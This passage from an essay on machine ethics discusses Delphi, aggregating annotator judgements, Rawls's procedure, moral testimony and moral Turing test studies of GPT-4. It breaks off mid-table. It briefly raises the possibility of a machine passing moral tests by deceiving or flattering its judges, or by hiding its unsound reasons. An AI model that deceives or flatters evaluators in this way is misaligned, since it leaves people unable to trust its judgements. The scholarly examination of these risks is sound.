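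Suppose 100 annotators judge whether praising the dreadful novel is wrong, and 60 say it is while 40 say it is fine. If the developers keep only the majority label, the training data will record the case as "wrong", just as it would if all 100 had agreed. With a smaller panel, the label also depends on which annotators happen to be chosen. Three chosen at random from the 100 have about a 65 per cent chance of reaching a majority for "wrong", so about a third of such panels would give the model the opposite label.

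Developers can instead keep every answer, as Jiang and colleagues did with the new data for Delphi+, a later version of their system. A model can then learn that opinion is split 60 to 40, but not why. The 40 percent may care less about honesty, or they may care about it as much as the others do but have assumed that the friend would keep his job.

Even an accurate record of the split in opinion does not settle what to do. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, ask whether a machine can learn anything about how to act from knowing that 70 per cent of annotators approve of an action. They mention a large survey on driverless cars in which most people preferred the car to hit overweight people rather than athletes. That preference is a fact about the respondents, and Fraser and colleagues think nobody should program it into a car.

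### Three judges and two reasons

Pooling opinions can also produce an inconsistent position. The standard example comes from judgement aggregation, which studies how groups combine their members' judgements. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. They agree that he is liable only if the contract was valid and he did what it prohibited.

| | Was the contract valid? | Did he do what it prohibited? | Is he liable? |
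|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reason for holding the defendant liable has the support of two of the three judges, but two of the three find him not liable. The majority's views are therefore inconsistent, even though each judge's views are consistent.

The same could happen with the novel. Suppose three annotators agree that praise is wrong if and only if the friend will act on it and is well enough to hear the truth. The first thinks both conditions hold, the second thinks he will act on it but isn't well enough, and the third thinks he is well enough but won't act on it. By majority vote, both conditions hold, yet the praise is not wrong. A model that learned these pooled answers would have learned a position that none of the annotators holds and that contradicts the rule they all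 accept.

More annotators would not necessarily help. If each judge is equally likely to give any of the four combinations of answers to the two questions, the majority on a panel of three will accept both reasons but reject the verdict in 6 of 64 possible cases, or about 9 per cent. With a very large panel, the figure approaches 25 per cent. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no method, majority voting included, can guarantee a complete and consistent set of answers if it counts everyone equally and settles each question by the same rule, using only the answers to that question.

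A court can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the reasons and deducing the verdict. Developers who collect only verdicts can't do this. But the problem arises only when people disagree about the reasons, and it is much less likely in the ordinary cases where Delphi did well. Pretraining text also includes whole arguments, in which each writer gives reasons for their own verdict, so a language model can learn several coherent positions. The risk is greater later in training, when developers use majority labels or fit a single reward model to many raters.

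### When a description becomes a prescription

Talat and colleagues mainly criticise Delphi's developers for presenting it as a description of people's moral views when they built it to issue moral judgements. A sociologist can report that most people think an act is wrong without condemning it, but Delphi responds to a description of an act with a verdict such as "it's wrong", which is a claim about how people ought to behave. Talat and colleagues argue that any system with such outputs will create and reinforce norms, whatever its developers intend.

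They also found that Delphi's answers mix different kinds of "should". Delphi labeled drinking soy milk "bad" for someone with a soy allergy, which is a point about health. Its answer about coffee was "you shouldn't" for both Mormons and pregnant women, although the reason is religious for Mormons and medical for pregnant women. "Should I do my homework?" could be about what the speaker wants, what would serve the speaker's goals, or what the rules require. A label of "good" or "bad" doesn't distinguish between these meanings.

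Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi, like an opinion survey, reports moral views without endorsing them. The World Values Survey has collected such views from many countries since 1981, and its staff would deny promoting the most popular answers. Jiang and colleagues say that treating Delphi's outputs as binding would require a further argument, which they do not offer, and they oppose using Delphi to make real decisions.

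Jiang and colleagues are right that one can study moral opinions without endorsing them, and a sentence can be worded as a prescription without the speaker prescribing anything, as when an interpreter translates a sermon. But a survey reports who answered and what share gave each answer, while Delphi gave only a verdict. It would have been more like a survey if it had answered that about 60 per cent of a certain group of American online workers would call the act wrong. The public sent Delphi more than four million queries, and Jiang and colleagues themselves cite research showing that people are more likely to think others should avoid an action if they believe most people do avoid it. The comparison helps developers of today's general assistants even less, because people use those assistants for advice.

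Talat and colleagues also object that a society revises its ethics through debate, and that a fixed average of past judgements gives nobody a chance to object. They call this "populism without democracy". The criticism fits Delphi well because Delphi gave no reasons that anyone could dispute. Users can at least argue with a current language model, but only within a single conversation.

### Whose opinions Delphi learned

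Fraser and colleagues tested what moral outlook, if any, Delphi had acquired by giving it three standard psychological questionnaires. They rewrote the questions as short statements that Delphi could classify as good, bad or neutral, and used several versions of most statements to reduce the effect of wording.

One questionnaire measures how much a person's moral judgements depend on autonomy (individual rights and freedoms), community, and divinity (purity and religious duty). Delphi's answers depended most on autonomy, then divinity, then community. On a second questionnaire, based on moral foundations theory, Delphi scored highest on care and fairness and lowest on loyalty. On a third, which measures two sides of utilitarianism, it agreed with every statement that everyone's well-being matters equally and with none that allowed harming someone for the greater good.

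Earlier studies had found a similar pattern among young, liberal and highly educated people in the West. Delphi's annotators seem to have been mostly young and educated, and studies of workers on the same online platform suggest that they lean liberal. Fraser and colleagues concluded that Delphi reflected the views of its annotators, and that its developers' attempt to collect diverse judgements had not produced a model that reflected diverse views.

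The evidence for this is indirect, since none of the datasets recorded its annotators' politics. Some of Delphi's answers also don't fit the pattern. People who base their ethics on autonomy seldom condemn acts that are disgusting but harmless, such as a family eating its dog after a car has killed it. Delphi classed all five such acts as wrong, along with 11 of 16 breaches of convention, including putting ketchup on a Caesar salad. It also rejected two contradictory statements, that an action can never be wrong if it conforms to tradition and that such an action may be wrong. Its answers reflected its annotators' priorities more clearly than any consistent set of principles.

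Abortion is a real example of a nearly 60–40 split. In a 2021 Pew poll, 59 per cent of Americans said it should be legal in all or most cases and 39 per cent said it should be illegal. Media reports on an early version of Delphi quoted its answer to "aborting a baby" as "It's murder". Fraser and colleagues got the answer "It's acceptable" from a later version. A user could not learn from either answer that Americans are divided.

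### Rawls's procedure

Jiang and colleagues use Rawls's work as the basis for their defence of learning from opinions. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), Rawls proposed a method with four main steps for getting from people's moral judgements to justified principles.

1. Identify competent judges. They need normal intelligence, knowledge of the facts, a willingness to reconsider, an awareness of their own biases, and the ability to imagine other people's interests as if they were their own. Their moral opinions play no part in the selection, because that would make the argument circular.
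2. Collect their considered judgements. The cases must be real, the judge must not stand to gain or suffer from the decision, and everyone concerned must have had a chance to speak. The judge must feel certain, and other competent judges must agree.
3. Find an "explication", a set of principles that would lead a competent person to the same judgements.
4. Test the principles. For example, they should help resolve difficult cases, and competent judges should still accept them after open discussion.

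The first two steps address the problem Hume's gap leaves by giving reasons to think that these people, in these conditions, are likely to be right. They also exclude the case of the novel. Rawls wrote that if competent judges disagree about a type of case, none of their verdicts on it should count.

Delphi follows much less of Rawls's procedure than the comparison suggests. Nobody selected its annotators for the intellectual virtues Rawls required. They mostly judged one-line descriptions, without inquiring into the facts or hearing from anyone involved. Rawls also required the principles to be in ordinary language that an average competent person could understand, but what Delphi learned is stored as 11 billion numerical parameters.

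In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls described ethics as working "from both ends" towards reflective equilibrium. When a principle and a judgement conflict, one revises whichever seems less credible. His 1951 paper had already allowed a principle to overturn judgements. In Rawls's example, people often blame others for traits they could not help having, but many stop when someone points out the principle this violates. Jiang and colleagues nevertheless present two-way revision as a later correction to the 1951 method, meant to guard against shared prejudice.

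Jiang and colleagues admit that Delphi "does not complete both ends of reflective equilibrium". As a first step towards completing both, they trained Delphi+ on a further 78,131 queries from the public, many of them about race, gender and other social identities. On the test of human-rights statements, Delphi+ had an error rate of 0.7 per cent, about half of Delphi's. They call this training an approximation of top-down guidance, but online workers again supplied the judgements, and the researchers' own principles affected only the choice of topics.

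*Unpacking the Ethical Value Alignment in Big Models* (2023) proposes training models directly through reflective equilibrium, combining high-priority principles with patterns from particular judgements. In Rawls's method, either the principles or the judgements can be revised, so if the principles always took precedence, this would be a top-down system with better data. Current language models can state a principle, identify a verdict that conflicts with it and revise one of the two. Which one they revise depends on which their training favours, so the reliability of the writers and raters still matters.

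Talat and colleagues also argued that conflicting judgements are a poor basis for a moral system, because a system built from them would contradict itself. Jiang and colleagues answer this well by pointing out that scientists also start with conflicting measurements and correct them through better sampling or better theory. The starting judgements don't have to be consistent as long as there is a way to resolve the conflicts, although Delphi had no such method.

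### A learner in a slave-holding society

Much of the text written in the American South in 1850, including laws, sermons, newspapers and notices of sale, took slavery for granted. Many Southern states made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read or write, so the people who knew most about slavery could write very little about it. A language model trained only on this text would usually predict approval of slavery if it predicted the text well. Talat and colleagues quote John Stuart Mill's remark that one age may find a belief absurd even though doubting it in an earlier age took "genius and courage". They expect future generations to condemn some of today's common opinions too.

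Defenders of learning from text point out that it also records dissent. Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, protested against slavery in 1688 by appealing to the rule that people should treat others as they want to be treated. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, published his account of it in 1845. A model trained on a wider range of text would learn these arguments and could repeat them on request.

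However, a model can learn an argument without accepting it. Nothing in pretraining makes the model favor the abolitionists, who wrote a small share of the text. A rule of siding with minorities would be no better, since dissenters are often wrong.

Checking for consistency would help a little, since it can reveal that some belief has to change, but it can't determine which one. Many slaveholders accepted the Quakers' rule, and a learner could notice that slavery violated it. But a slaveholder could restore consistency by denying that the rule applied to enslaved people, and many did.

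Text also records facts that a model could use to assess moral opinions. Defenders of slavery often claimed in newspapers that enslaved people were content, but the same newspapers printed advertisements for runaways, some of which described scars from whipping. In 1851 the physician Samuel Cartwright attributed the escapes to a mental illness. A model trained to predict all of this text would have good evidence that the claim of contentment was false, and could give less weight to moral judgments that depended on it.

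Rawls's conditions would help too. They exclude the judgement of anyone who stands to gain, which disqualifies slaveholders, and they require a hearing for everyone concerned, which enslaved people did not get. Neither condition assumes that slavery is wrong. A learner that weighted opinions by these conditions instead of by how often they appeared could side with the abolitionists for good reasons.

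But someone would have to train the model to weigh opinions like this, and developers in 1850 might not have wanted to. In *Can AI be Taught to Respect Ethical Boundaries?* (2026), the bioethicist Larry Churchill accepts that AI systems might develop morally over time, but thinks it naive to assume that they would take up the best human traits rather than greed and destructiveness. Human reformers faced a similar difficulty, since they grew up among the opinions they came to reject. Their example shows that a learner can go beyond its teachers, but it doesn't show that learning to predict text is enough to do so. Researchers could investigate this by training a model only on text from before the abolition movement and seeing whether it would condemn slavery after someone pointed out the conflicts between its own beliefs.

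### Taking verdicts on trust

Even if the writers were right, a learner that accepted their verdicts might still lack something. The philosopher Alison Hills argued this about people who rely on moral testimony in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). It seems odd to ask a friend whether it is acceptable to eat meat, accept her answer and act on it without thinking further, but it would not seem odd to trust her about whether animals feel pain.

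Hills thinks that trusting a reliable friend can give you moral knowledge but not moral understanding. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, describes understanding as grasping why a moral claim is true, which involves six abilities. Someone who understands why it would be wrong to praise the dreadful novel can usually

1. follow another person's explanation of why it is wrong;
2. explain this in their own words;
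3. conclude that praise is wrong from the fact that the friend will give up his income because of it;
4. draw the right conclusion in a similar case, such as that of a friend about to mortgage her house to open a restaurant;
5. give the right reason when told only that praising the novel is wrong;
6. give the right reason in the similar case when told only the verdict.

People usually have to develop these abilities through practice. Hills values them partly because they help people judge new cases, and partly because they let people do the right thing for the right reason. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone told him to has acted rightly, but in her view his action lacks moral worth.

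Delphi was much like someone who takes verdicts on trust. It could often extend them to similar cases, which is part of the fourth ability, but it could not explain them. A current language model was trained on reasons as well as verdicts, and it can at least appear to do all six things on Hills's list, which does not mention feelings or consciousness. Pretraining also gave it something like practice, because it had to predict each step of many arguments before seeing what the writer had put. But training rewarded it for matching the writer's explanation, whether or not that explanation was correct, so it practised rationalising whenever the writer was rationalising.

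So the argument about testimony is a strong objection to learning from verdicts alone, but a much weaker one to learning from reasons. To understand in Hills's sense, a model would also need to judge that the friend's income is why praise is wrong. A model that produced explanations and verdicts by separate processes might pass the second and fifth tests without making that judgement. The third and fourth tests are better evidence of it, because they require the model to reach the verdict from the reason.

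In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Paulina Sliwa argues against Hills that moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong. She also argues that Hills cannot explain why first-hand experience matters so much to moral understanding. On Sliwa's view, fluent explanations matter less, but a model's lack of experience might limit what it can know.

Understanding may also matter less than reliability for some purposes. The philosopher Karen Jones describes Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it, and argues that he should trust women who are better at it. Hills agrees that people with poor judgement should sometimes do as others tell them. *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), a blog post replying to Hills, accepts that testimony gives only knowledge but denies that anyone would understand more by ignoring reliable testimony.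 So a machine that merely accepted sound verdicts could still be useful, though it would probably fail in cases unlike those its sources had considered.

### If there are no moral truths

People who object that text records only opinion seem to assume that there is something else to record. Moral realists believe there is, because they think some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a realist could compare collecting moral judgements to guessing the number of marbles in a jar, where the average of many guesses is often closer than a single guess. Talat and colleagues discuss a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average was very nearly right. They reply that anyone can check an ox's weight, but morality has no single answer that anyone can verify in this way.

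A more basic difficulty is that averaging opinions works only if people's errors tend to cancel out. Suppose 101 people judge a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If a shared prejudice reduces each person's chance to 40 per cent, the majority will be right only about 2 per cent of the time, and a larger crowd will do even worse. So even if moral realism is true and there are moral facts for a model to discover, learning from people's opinions may not lead the model to them.

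Anti-realists deny that there are moral truths independent of what people think or feel, but they disagree about what follows from this. J. L. Mackie held that people who make moral judgements claim an objective authority that nothing has, so the judgements are all false. If he was correct, a machine could not learn what is right from text or anything else. It could still learn what people value and help them live together.

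A simple relativist thinks that what is right in a society is whatever that society approves of. On this view, there is little gap between opinion and rightness, so an accurate survey of opinion is a good moral guide. But the view implies that the first abolitionists in a slave-holding society were mistaken, and it doesn't settle what is right when a society is divided 60 to 40.

Constructivists connect morality to human attitudes. They hold that a moral claim is correct if it would result from suitable reasoning, such as reasoning that is informed, consistent and impartial. On this view, text would be good raw material, but a majority could still be wrong because it had reasoned badly. Rawls took a related position in 1951, when he wrote that the objectivity of moral knowledge depends on whether there is a reasonable method for testing moral rules, not on whether "ideal value entities" exist.

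R. M. Hare and Peter Singer objected that Rawls's method is subjective because it tests principles against what people already think. O'Neil, in *On Rawls' Justification Procedure*, replies that any method must appeal to a moral consensus at some point, and that Rawls counts only a consensus among competent judges. O'Neil concedes that different societies might reach conflicting but equally valid judgements, though he thinks this unlikely. If it did happen, some questions would have no single correct answer, and a model trained on text from all those societies would answer them most accurately by setting out the competing views and the case for each.

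## Does it matter if people cannot tell a machine's moral judgements from a person's?

A machine's answers to moral questions are hard to score when people disagree about the right answer, but researchers can still compare them with a person's. In 2000 the philosophers Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed doing this with a moral Turing test, which would let people assess a machine without first settling which ethical theory is correct.

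### The moral Turing test and its comparative version

The moral Turing test is Turing's imitation game with the conversation limited to morality. Judges question a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judges identify it no more often than they would by guessing. Someone can talk well about morality and still behave badly, so Allen, Varner and Zinser also considered a version in which judges read descriptions of what a person and a machine have done, with identifying details removed.

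In either version, a machine can fail by behaving better than people. Suppose a person returns most of the many lost wallets they find, while a machine returns all of those it finds. After reading enough reports, a judge could pick out the machine by its honesty. Allen, Varner and Zinser therefore added a comparative test, in which judges say which of the two is morally better, and the machine passes if it does at least as well as the person. They accepted that this test might still be too easy, because people often behave badly and designers may want more from a machine.

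### GPT-4 and the undergraduates

*Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) reports modified forms of both tests. The researchers believed they were the first to run such tests systematically. They used ten short descriptions of misconduct: five moral wrongs, such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint, and five breaches of convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. They asked 68 undergraduates on an introductory philosophy course to explain why each act was or was not wrong, and kept the best answer for each act. They also put the questions to GPT-4 and kept its first answer to each. The student answer they kept for the robbery was that the man had "robbed a hard-working person of their money just to feed his addiction". GPT-4's answer was that the robbery was "a violation of the passerby's right to safety and personal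 autonomy".

The researchers analysed responses from 286 of the 299 American adults who completed the survey, after checking that they had paid attention. The participants first compared the answers in each pair without being told that a machine had written any of them, and only seven people guessed this. Participants rated GPT-4's answers as more virtuous, intelligent, fair, trustworthy and rational, agreed with them more, and thought their author was a better person. Ratings of compassion, emotion and bias did not differ reliably.

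GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test, but by a smaller margin than this list suggests. Over the ten pairs, each participant chose GPT-4 more often than the student by an average of 3.0 choices for intelligence, 2.1 for agreement and only 1.2 for virtue. On virtue, a typical participant might have chosen GPT-4 five times and the student four, with no preference in the remaining pair.

The researchers then revealed that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair and asked participants to identify it. On average, participants chose correctly about 71 per cent of the time. Accuracy ranged from 58 per cent for the answers about setting a fire to 82 per cent for those about trying on a shirt in a store. It was reliably above chance for every pair except the one about the fire. GPT-4 therefore failed the original test but passed the comparative one, a combination that Allen, Varner and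 Zinser had foreseen.

Aharoni and colleagues suggest that people may have recognised GPT-4 because its answers seemed better, but their results offer little support for this. GPT-4's lead in quality was larger for moral wrongs than for breaches of convention, yet participants were slightly better at identifying it on breaches of convention. When asked what differed between the answers, 70 per cent mentioned word choice and 70 per cent mentioned length. GPT-4's answers were about a quarter longer, averaging 405 characters against 324. Style may also explain why people preferred them, as the published reply *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025) argues.

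### An advice columnist as the opponent

In a 2025 paper, Danica Dillion, Debanjan Mondal, Niket Tandon and Kurt Gray compared advice from GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, with published advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times column The Ethicist. Appiah is a more demanding comparison than undergraduates writing a few sentences for a survey. According to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, 900 people recruited online rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. The Decoder reports that the comparison covered 50 dilemmas and that the raters saw no significant difference in nuance. In a companion experiment, GPT's explanations of moral judgements also scored slightly higher than those of ordinary people.

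GPT-4o may have had an unfair advantage, because some of its training text came from the period when Appiah's columns appeared. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) avoided this problem in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* by testing GPT-4 on twenty dilemmas that the newspaper published after the model's release. They also showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies so that it could match his style. Participants who saw both unlabelled pieces of advice chose GPT-4's in 57 per cent of cases. Those who rated one piece at a time found the two sources about equally useful.

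Meincke and colleagues also recruited people who knew more about ethics than the average online participant, including academics, pastors and a rabbi. Eleven of these experts made direct comparisons and chose GPT-4's advice 55.5 per cent of the time, while business students chose it 51.3 per cent of the time. Neither figure differs reliably from an even split. The results give no sign that the experts were less impressed by GPT-4's advice than other participants were, but a panel of eleven could easily miss a moderate preference in either direction.

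### What people believe about the source

Readers may find a machine's moral answers less persuasive once they suspect a machine wrote them. *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) studied this with 60 scenarios, ranging from trivial choices, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer, to well-known dilemmas, such as whether to shove a bystander off a bridge to stop a runaway boxcar and save five people. Thirty people and two models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family answered yes or no and gave a short justification. Another 230 people then read a selection of the answers, said whether they agreed, and guessed whether a person or a machine had written each one, earning a small bonus for each correct guess.

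Participants correctly identified whether a person or a model had written an answer 64 per cent of the time when the model was text-davinci-002, and 71 per cent of the time when it was the newer text-davinci-003. The models often repeated the question's wording, for instance by beginning "Yes, it is appropriate because", and participants learned to treat the word "appropriate" as a sign of a machine. They also associated machines with words about costs and benefits, such as "save", although neither model endorsed sacrificing one person for several more often than people did.

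On the most emotional dilemmas, participants agreed more with text-davinci-003's answers than with people's. Yet overall they agreed less with answers they believed a machine had written, whoever had written them. This does not show that the belief caused the disagreement, since someone who dislikes an answer may decide for that reason that it came from a machine.

Meincke and colleagues provide better evidence about cause because they randomly assigned who saw labels. In an experiment with 642 people, participants judged GPT-4's advice more useful than Appiah's in 53.7 per cent of cases without labels and 46.8 per cent with them. The advice was the same, so the label must have lowered GPT-4's share by about seven percentage points. The researchers asked a third group, who saw no advice, whose advice they would like to receive, and they chose the AI in only 27.4 per cent of cases. The gap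 between this figure and the 46.8 per cent is harder to interpret because the two groups answered different questions.

The models in all these experiments are at least two years old, and GPT-3.5 dates from 2022. Garcia and colleagues expect the effect of believing that a machine wrote an answer to persist with newer models, but say that researchers need to measure the detection rates again. Those rates could rise or fall. They might fall if models were told to pass as ordinary people. The experiments did not give GPT-4 or the original GPT-3.5 models such instructions, which made a large difference in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. But a model may also have habits that only a series of answers reveals. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes an experiment in which two models, including GPT-4o, rated 60 situations. Their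 ratings correlated highly with those of 940 people but differed clearly in 52 of the situations. The models tended to rate good acts as better than people did and bad acts as worse, so someone who saw all 60 ratings might well recognise the machine.

### Follow-up questions and lay readers

These participants could not reply to what they read, so the experiments left out the oral examination that Turing thought would distinguish understanding from parroting. GPT-4 wrote that robbing someone for drug money also perpetuates "a cycle of addiction and harm". An examiner could have asked whether the robbery would be less wrong if the man had needed the money for insulin, or worse if the victim were poor. The passage shows only that GPT-4 could state a reason, and a good answer would show that it could also apply that reason to a different case.

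Being able to ask questions may matter less for spotting a machine than for finding out what it understands. Jones had people read transcripts of earlier Turing tests and found that they identified the machine about as well as the original interrogators had. But the transcripts included the interrogators' questions and the witnesses' replies, so the readers still benefited from someone else's questioning.

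Blind ratings also measure how persuasive an answer is, and a persuasive answer may not be sound. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that it seems "wrongheaded" to assume that online workers casually assessing a dilemma are more reliable than Appiah, who may have thought about it for a long time. A hurried reader might reject a good answer because it is unwelcome. Christian Terwiesch, one of Meincke's co-authors, accepted that it is hard to separate the appeal of a model's advice from its delivery.

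Marcus's objection shows only that the ratings cannot settle whether Appiah's advice was better. In easy cases such as the robbery, most adults can tell whether an explanation mentions the right facts, so their ratings are some evidence of its quality. But in a hard case, readers who have missed a consideration themselves will not mark an answer down for leaving it out.

### Block's table and the length of the test

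Ned Block imagined a creature that looks up every reply in a table, which is a problem for moral tests as well as for tests of intelligence. Block held that any intelligence in its replies belongs to the people who wrote the table. In a moral version, those people would have done all the moral reasoning. A judge might admire the creature's answer about a friend's dreadful novel even though the creature had only looked it up.

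For the experiments with single answers, the table could be small, so the usual reply that it would be impossibly large fails. Aharoni and colleagues asked ten fixed questions, so ten entries would have been enough. If a good moral philosopher had written them, they would probably have beaten the undergraduates' answers as well.

Follow-up questions make a table of stored answers much less practical. Suppose an examiner can choose among 1,000 questions at each turn. The table needs 1,000 entries for the first question, a million to cover every sequence of two, a billion for three and 10^30 for ten. A machine that still answers well after ten unpredictable questions must therefore be working out at least part of what it writes, which is a practical reason to use a longer test.

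Language models can memorise passages that appear often in their training text, although they do not look up whole answers in a table. The footbridge dilemma is one of the most discussed examples in moral philosophy, so a model may have learned a standard defence of either answer. Meincke and colleagues reduced this risk by using columns that appeared after GPT-4's release, but a new dilemma about infidelity may still closely resemble many old ones.

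### Arnold and Scheutz on imitation

In 2016 Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz argued that imitation is the wrong basis for a moral test, even when the judges consider actions as well as conversation. They thought a machine could pass by deceiving the judges, or despite inadequate reasoning that no one could see. It might also have to behave worse than it could. For example, a hospital robot that never forgot a patient's request for privacy might have to forget occasionally to pass as a human nurse.

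Garcia and colleagues told a GPT-3.5 model to rewrite text-davinci-002's answers in simpler language, shorten them and add occasional spelling mistakes, while keeping the same ideas. Participants then found it harder to identify the machine, and their accuracy on the most emotional dilemmas fell below 60 per cent. The machine had improved by the standard of the original moral Turing test, although its moral judgement was no better.

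In the comparative test, a machine no longer has to resemble a person, so it has no reason to misspell words or forget requests. It could still win by deceiving the judges, either by flattering them or by giving an attractive reason that had no part in producing its verdict, and judges who see only the answer could not tell.

Arnold and Scheutz proposed verification instead. Designers would build systems whose reasoning other people can inspect, and would show that this reasoning reliably predicts what the system does. This is a better standard for a robot that gives out medicine, because the people responsible for it need to know what it will do in untested situations. But a language model is much harder to verify this way than a program of explicit rules. Researchers can find some internal patterns related to moral concerns, as Yu and colleagues did, but they cannot yet read a complete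 line of reasoning from them. Designers of language models will therefore still need to test behaviour, alongside whatever inspection is possible.

### People as the standard

Another objection is that resembling people is a poor moral goal. In a slave-holding society in 1850, a machine that defended slavery would have been hard to distinguish from many people, while one that condemned it would have stood out. The comparative test would not have helped if slaveholders had been the judges, since they would have rated the machine that condemned slavery as morally worse. Both tests rely on a human standard that can be wrong, which is behaviour in the original test and opinion in the comparative one.

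The comparison also depends on which people the researchers choose. GPT-4 did better than the undergraduates on seven qualities, but roughly matched Appiah in usefulness. Neither result shows that GPT-4's advice was good enough to follow. If the person's advice and the machine's both leave out that a friend is about to give up his income, a judge can fairly rate them as equal, but the friend will be no better off.

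Averaging the scores creates another problem. A machine that gave slightly better answers than a person to nine questions but recommended something appalling in the tenth might still win overall, although most people would reject a human adviser with that record. A test could also require every answer to meet a minimum standard, but somebody would have to decide what that standard is. That would bring back the disagreement about ethics that Allen, Varner and Zinser had hoped to avoid.

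### What a pass is evidence of

Defenders of the test can accept many of these criticisms by claiming less for it. *The Moral Turing Test* defends it as a good sufficiency test for whether an artificial intelligence acts morally. On this view, a machine that passes acts morally, but one that fails may also act morally. The honest machine that gives itself away by returning every wallet is therefore not a counterexample.

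But Block's table and Arnold and Scheutz's deceptive machine would pass without deserving to, which counts directly against the claim that passing is sufficient. Defenders can appeal to Turing's polite convention, since people also judge one another by words and conduct. This reply is reasonable when the evidence is as varied as it is between friends, who see each other tired, tempted and under pressure over many years, but it is a weak defence of a test made up of short written answers.

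Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, object that such tests measure conversation, whereas morality is mainly about what people do. Their objection applies more to the experiments than to Allen, Varner and Zinser's version, which uses descriptions of actions. It also applies less to an adviser than to a robot, because giving advice is itself an action with consequences. Even so, a model's advice against deceit does not show that the model would refuse to deceive someone when it had a task to complete.

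GPT-4's success still shows that a machine can explain ordinary wrongs at least as persuasively as a capable student, which is evidence of moral performance. It also counts against the expectation that a machine without feelings will sound cold. Aharoni and colleagues compare GPT-4 to psychopaths, who are said to "know the words but not the music", partly because its answers did not stand out for emotion or compassion, but the students' answers did not stand out for compassion either. If the students felt something about the robbery that GPT-4 did not, readers could not detect it in the students' answers.

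These results matter in practice whether or not GPT-4 understood anything. People may follow advice they find trustworthy, and Aharoni and colleagues worry that they will do so uncritically. Labelling the source only partly reduces this risk, since participants who knew which advice came from GPT-4 still preferred it almost half the time. A label also lowers people's opinion of both good and bad advice, so it does little to help them tell the two apart.

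A more demanding comparison would give stronger evidence of competence. Experienced ethicists could question a model and a thoughtful person at length about unpublished cases, changing the facts as they went, and then assess transcripts edited to hide differences in style. If the model did as well as the person, a small table of answers or a polished manner could not easily explain its success. The ethicists would have good reason to think that the model could adjust its moral judgements to new facts, but its own explanation would still be their only evidence of why it reached those judgements.

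## Do models respond to moral reasons or to wording?

A model that changes its advice when an examiner changes the facts is doing more than reciting a stored answer, but it may be responding to the new wording rather than the new facts. For example, adding that the friend who wrote the dreadful novel has a large inheritance introduces both a new fact and new words, and either could change the reply. Researchers can separate the two by changing one and holding the other nearly constant. A model that responds to moral reasons should revise its verdict when a relevant fact changes, even if the edit is a single letter, and keep it when the edit is irrelevant, even if the edit is a whole paragraph.

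### The roadmap in *Nature*

In February 2026 Julia Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, published *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, a plan for such tests, in *Nature*. They argue that existing tests can show moral performance but not moral competence. One obstacle is the facsimile problem, which is that a model may imitate moral reasoning well without doing any. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of the university where co-author Joshua May teaches, models have in effect memorised the questions experts wrote for testing people, along with the commentary on the answers. The paper therefore calls for unfamiliar cases that will mislead a model that relies on resemblance to familiar ones.

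In one example, a man's father donates sperm so that the man and his wife can have a child. The man would then raise his own half-sibling. A description of this arrangement shares many words with a description of incest, and Stanford's lecture *Moral evaluations* pairs it with a version in which the wife and her father-in-law have sex. But the usual objections to incest do not apply to the donation. Nobody has sex with a relative, and the wife and her father-in-law are not related by blood, so the child runs no special risk of inherited disease.

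A researcher could add a case that sounds harmless but raises one of the real objections. A model that responds to moral reasons should then give a different pattern of answers from one that responds to wording.

| Case | If the model follows wording | If the model follows reasons |
|---|---|---|
| The wife has sex with her husband's father in order to conceive | Wrong, because it is incest | Wrong or doubtful, because of the harm to the marriage and family |
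| A clinic uses the father-in-law's sperm | Wrong, because it is incest | Acceptable, perhaps with worries about family pressure |
| A clinic uses sperm from donor 214, whose file shows that he and the wife have the same mother | Acceptable | Wrong, because the child's parents would be half-siblings |

The clinic case with the father-in-law cannot show on its own whether a model responds to moral reasons or to wording, because an objection to it might rest on a good reason, such as pressure on the wife to agree. The model's pattern of answers across all the cases and its stated reasons are more informative.

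Haas and colleagues also point out that one case can involve many considerations, and that how much each matters depends on context. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but is fine when planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. They propose writing a case with replaceable details, some morally relevant and some not. Five details with two versions each would give 2^5 = 32 versions of the case, enough to estimate how much each detail changes the verdict on average. Researchers should also vary the format, since some models have given opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and open-ended form.

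Pluralism is a further problem because norms differ between cultures and professions, so a competent answer in one place may be a poor one in another. The paper suggests a worldwide effort to develop tests for particular cultures, but someone would still have to decide which answers are acceptable when members of a culture disagree. Stanford's lecture notes include a question about this difficulty. May doubts that current systems are morally competent but thinks future ones might be.

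### Small edits that change the meaning

In 2023 Danica Dillion and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios had a correlation of 0.95 with people's ratings. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, took 30 of these scenarios and altered a word or two in each to change its meaning. They asked 374 Americans to rate either the original or the altered versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical), and had four models rate both sets. Some average ratings appear below, with the original first.

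| Original | Change | People | GPT-4o-mini |
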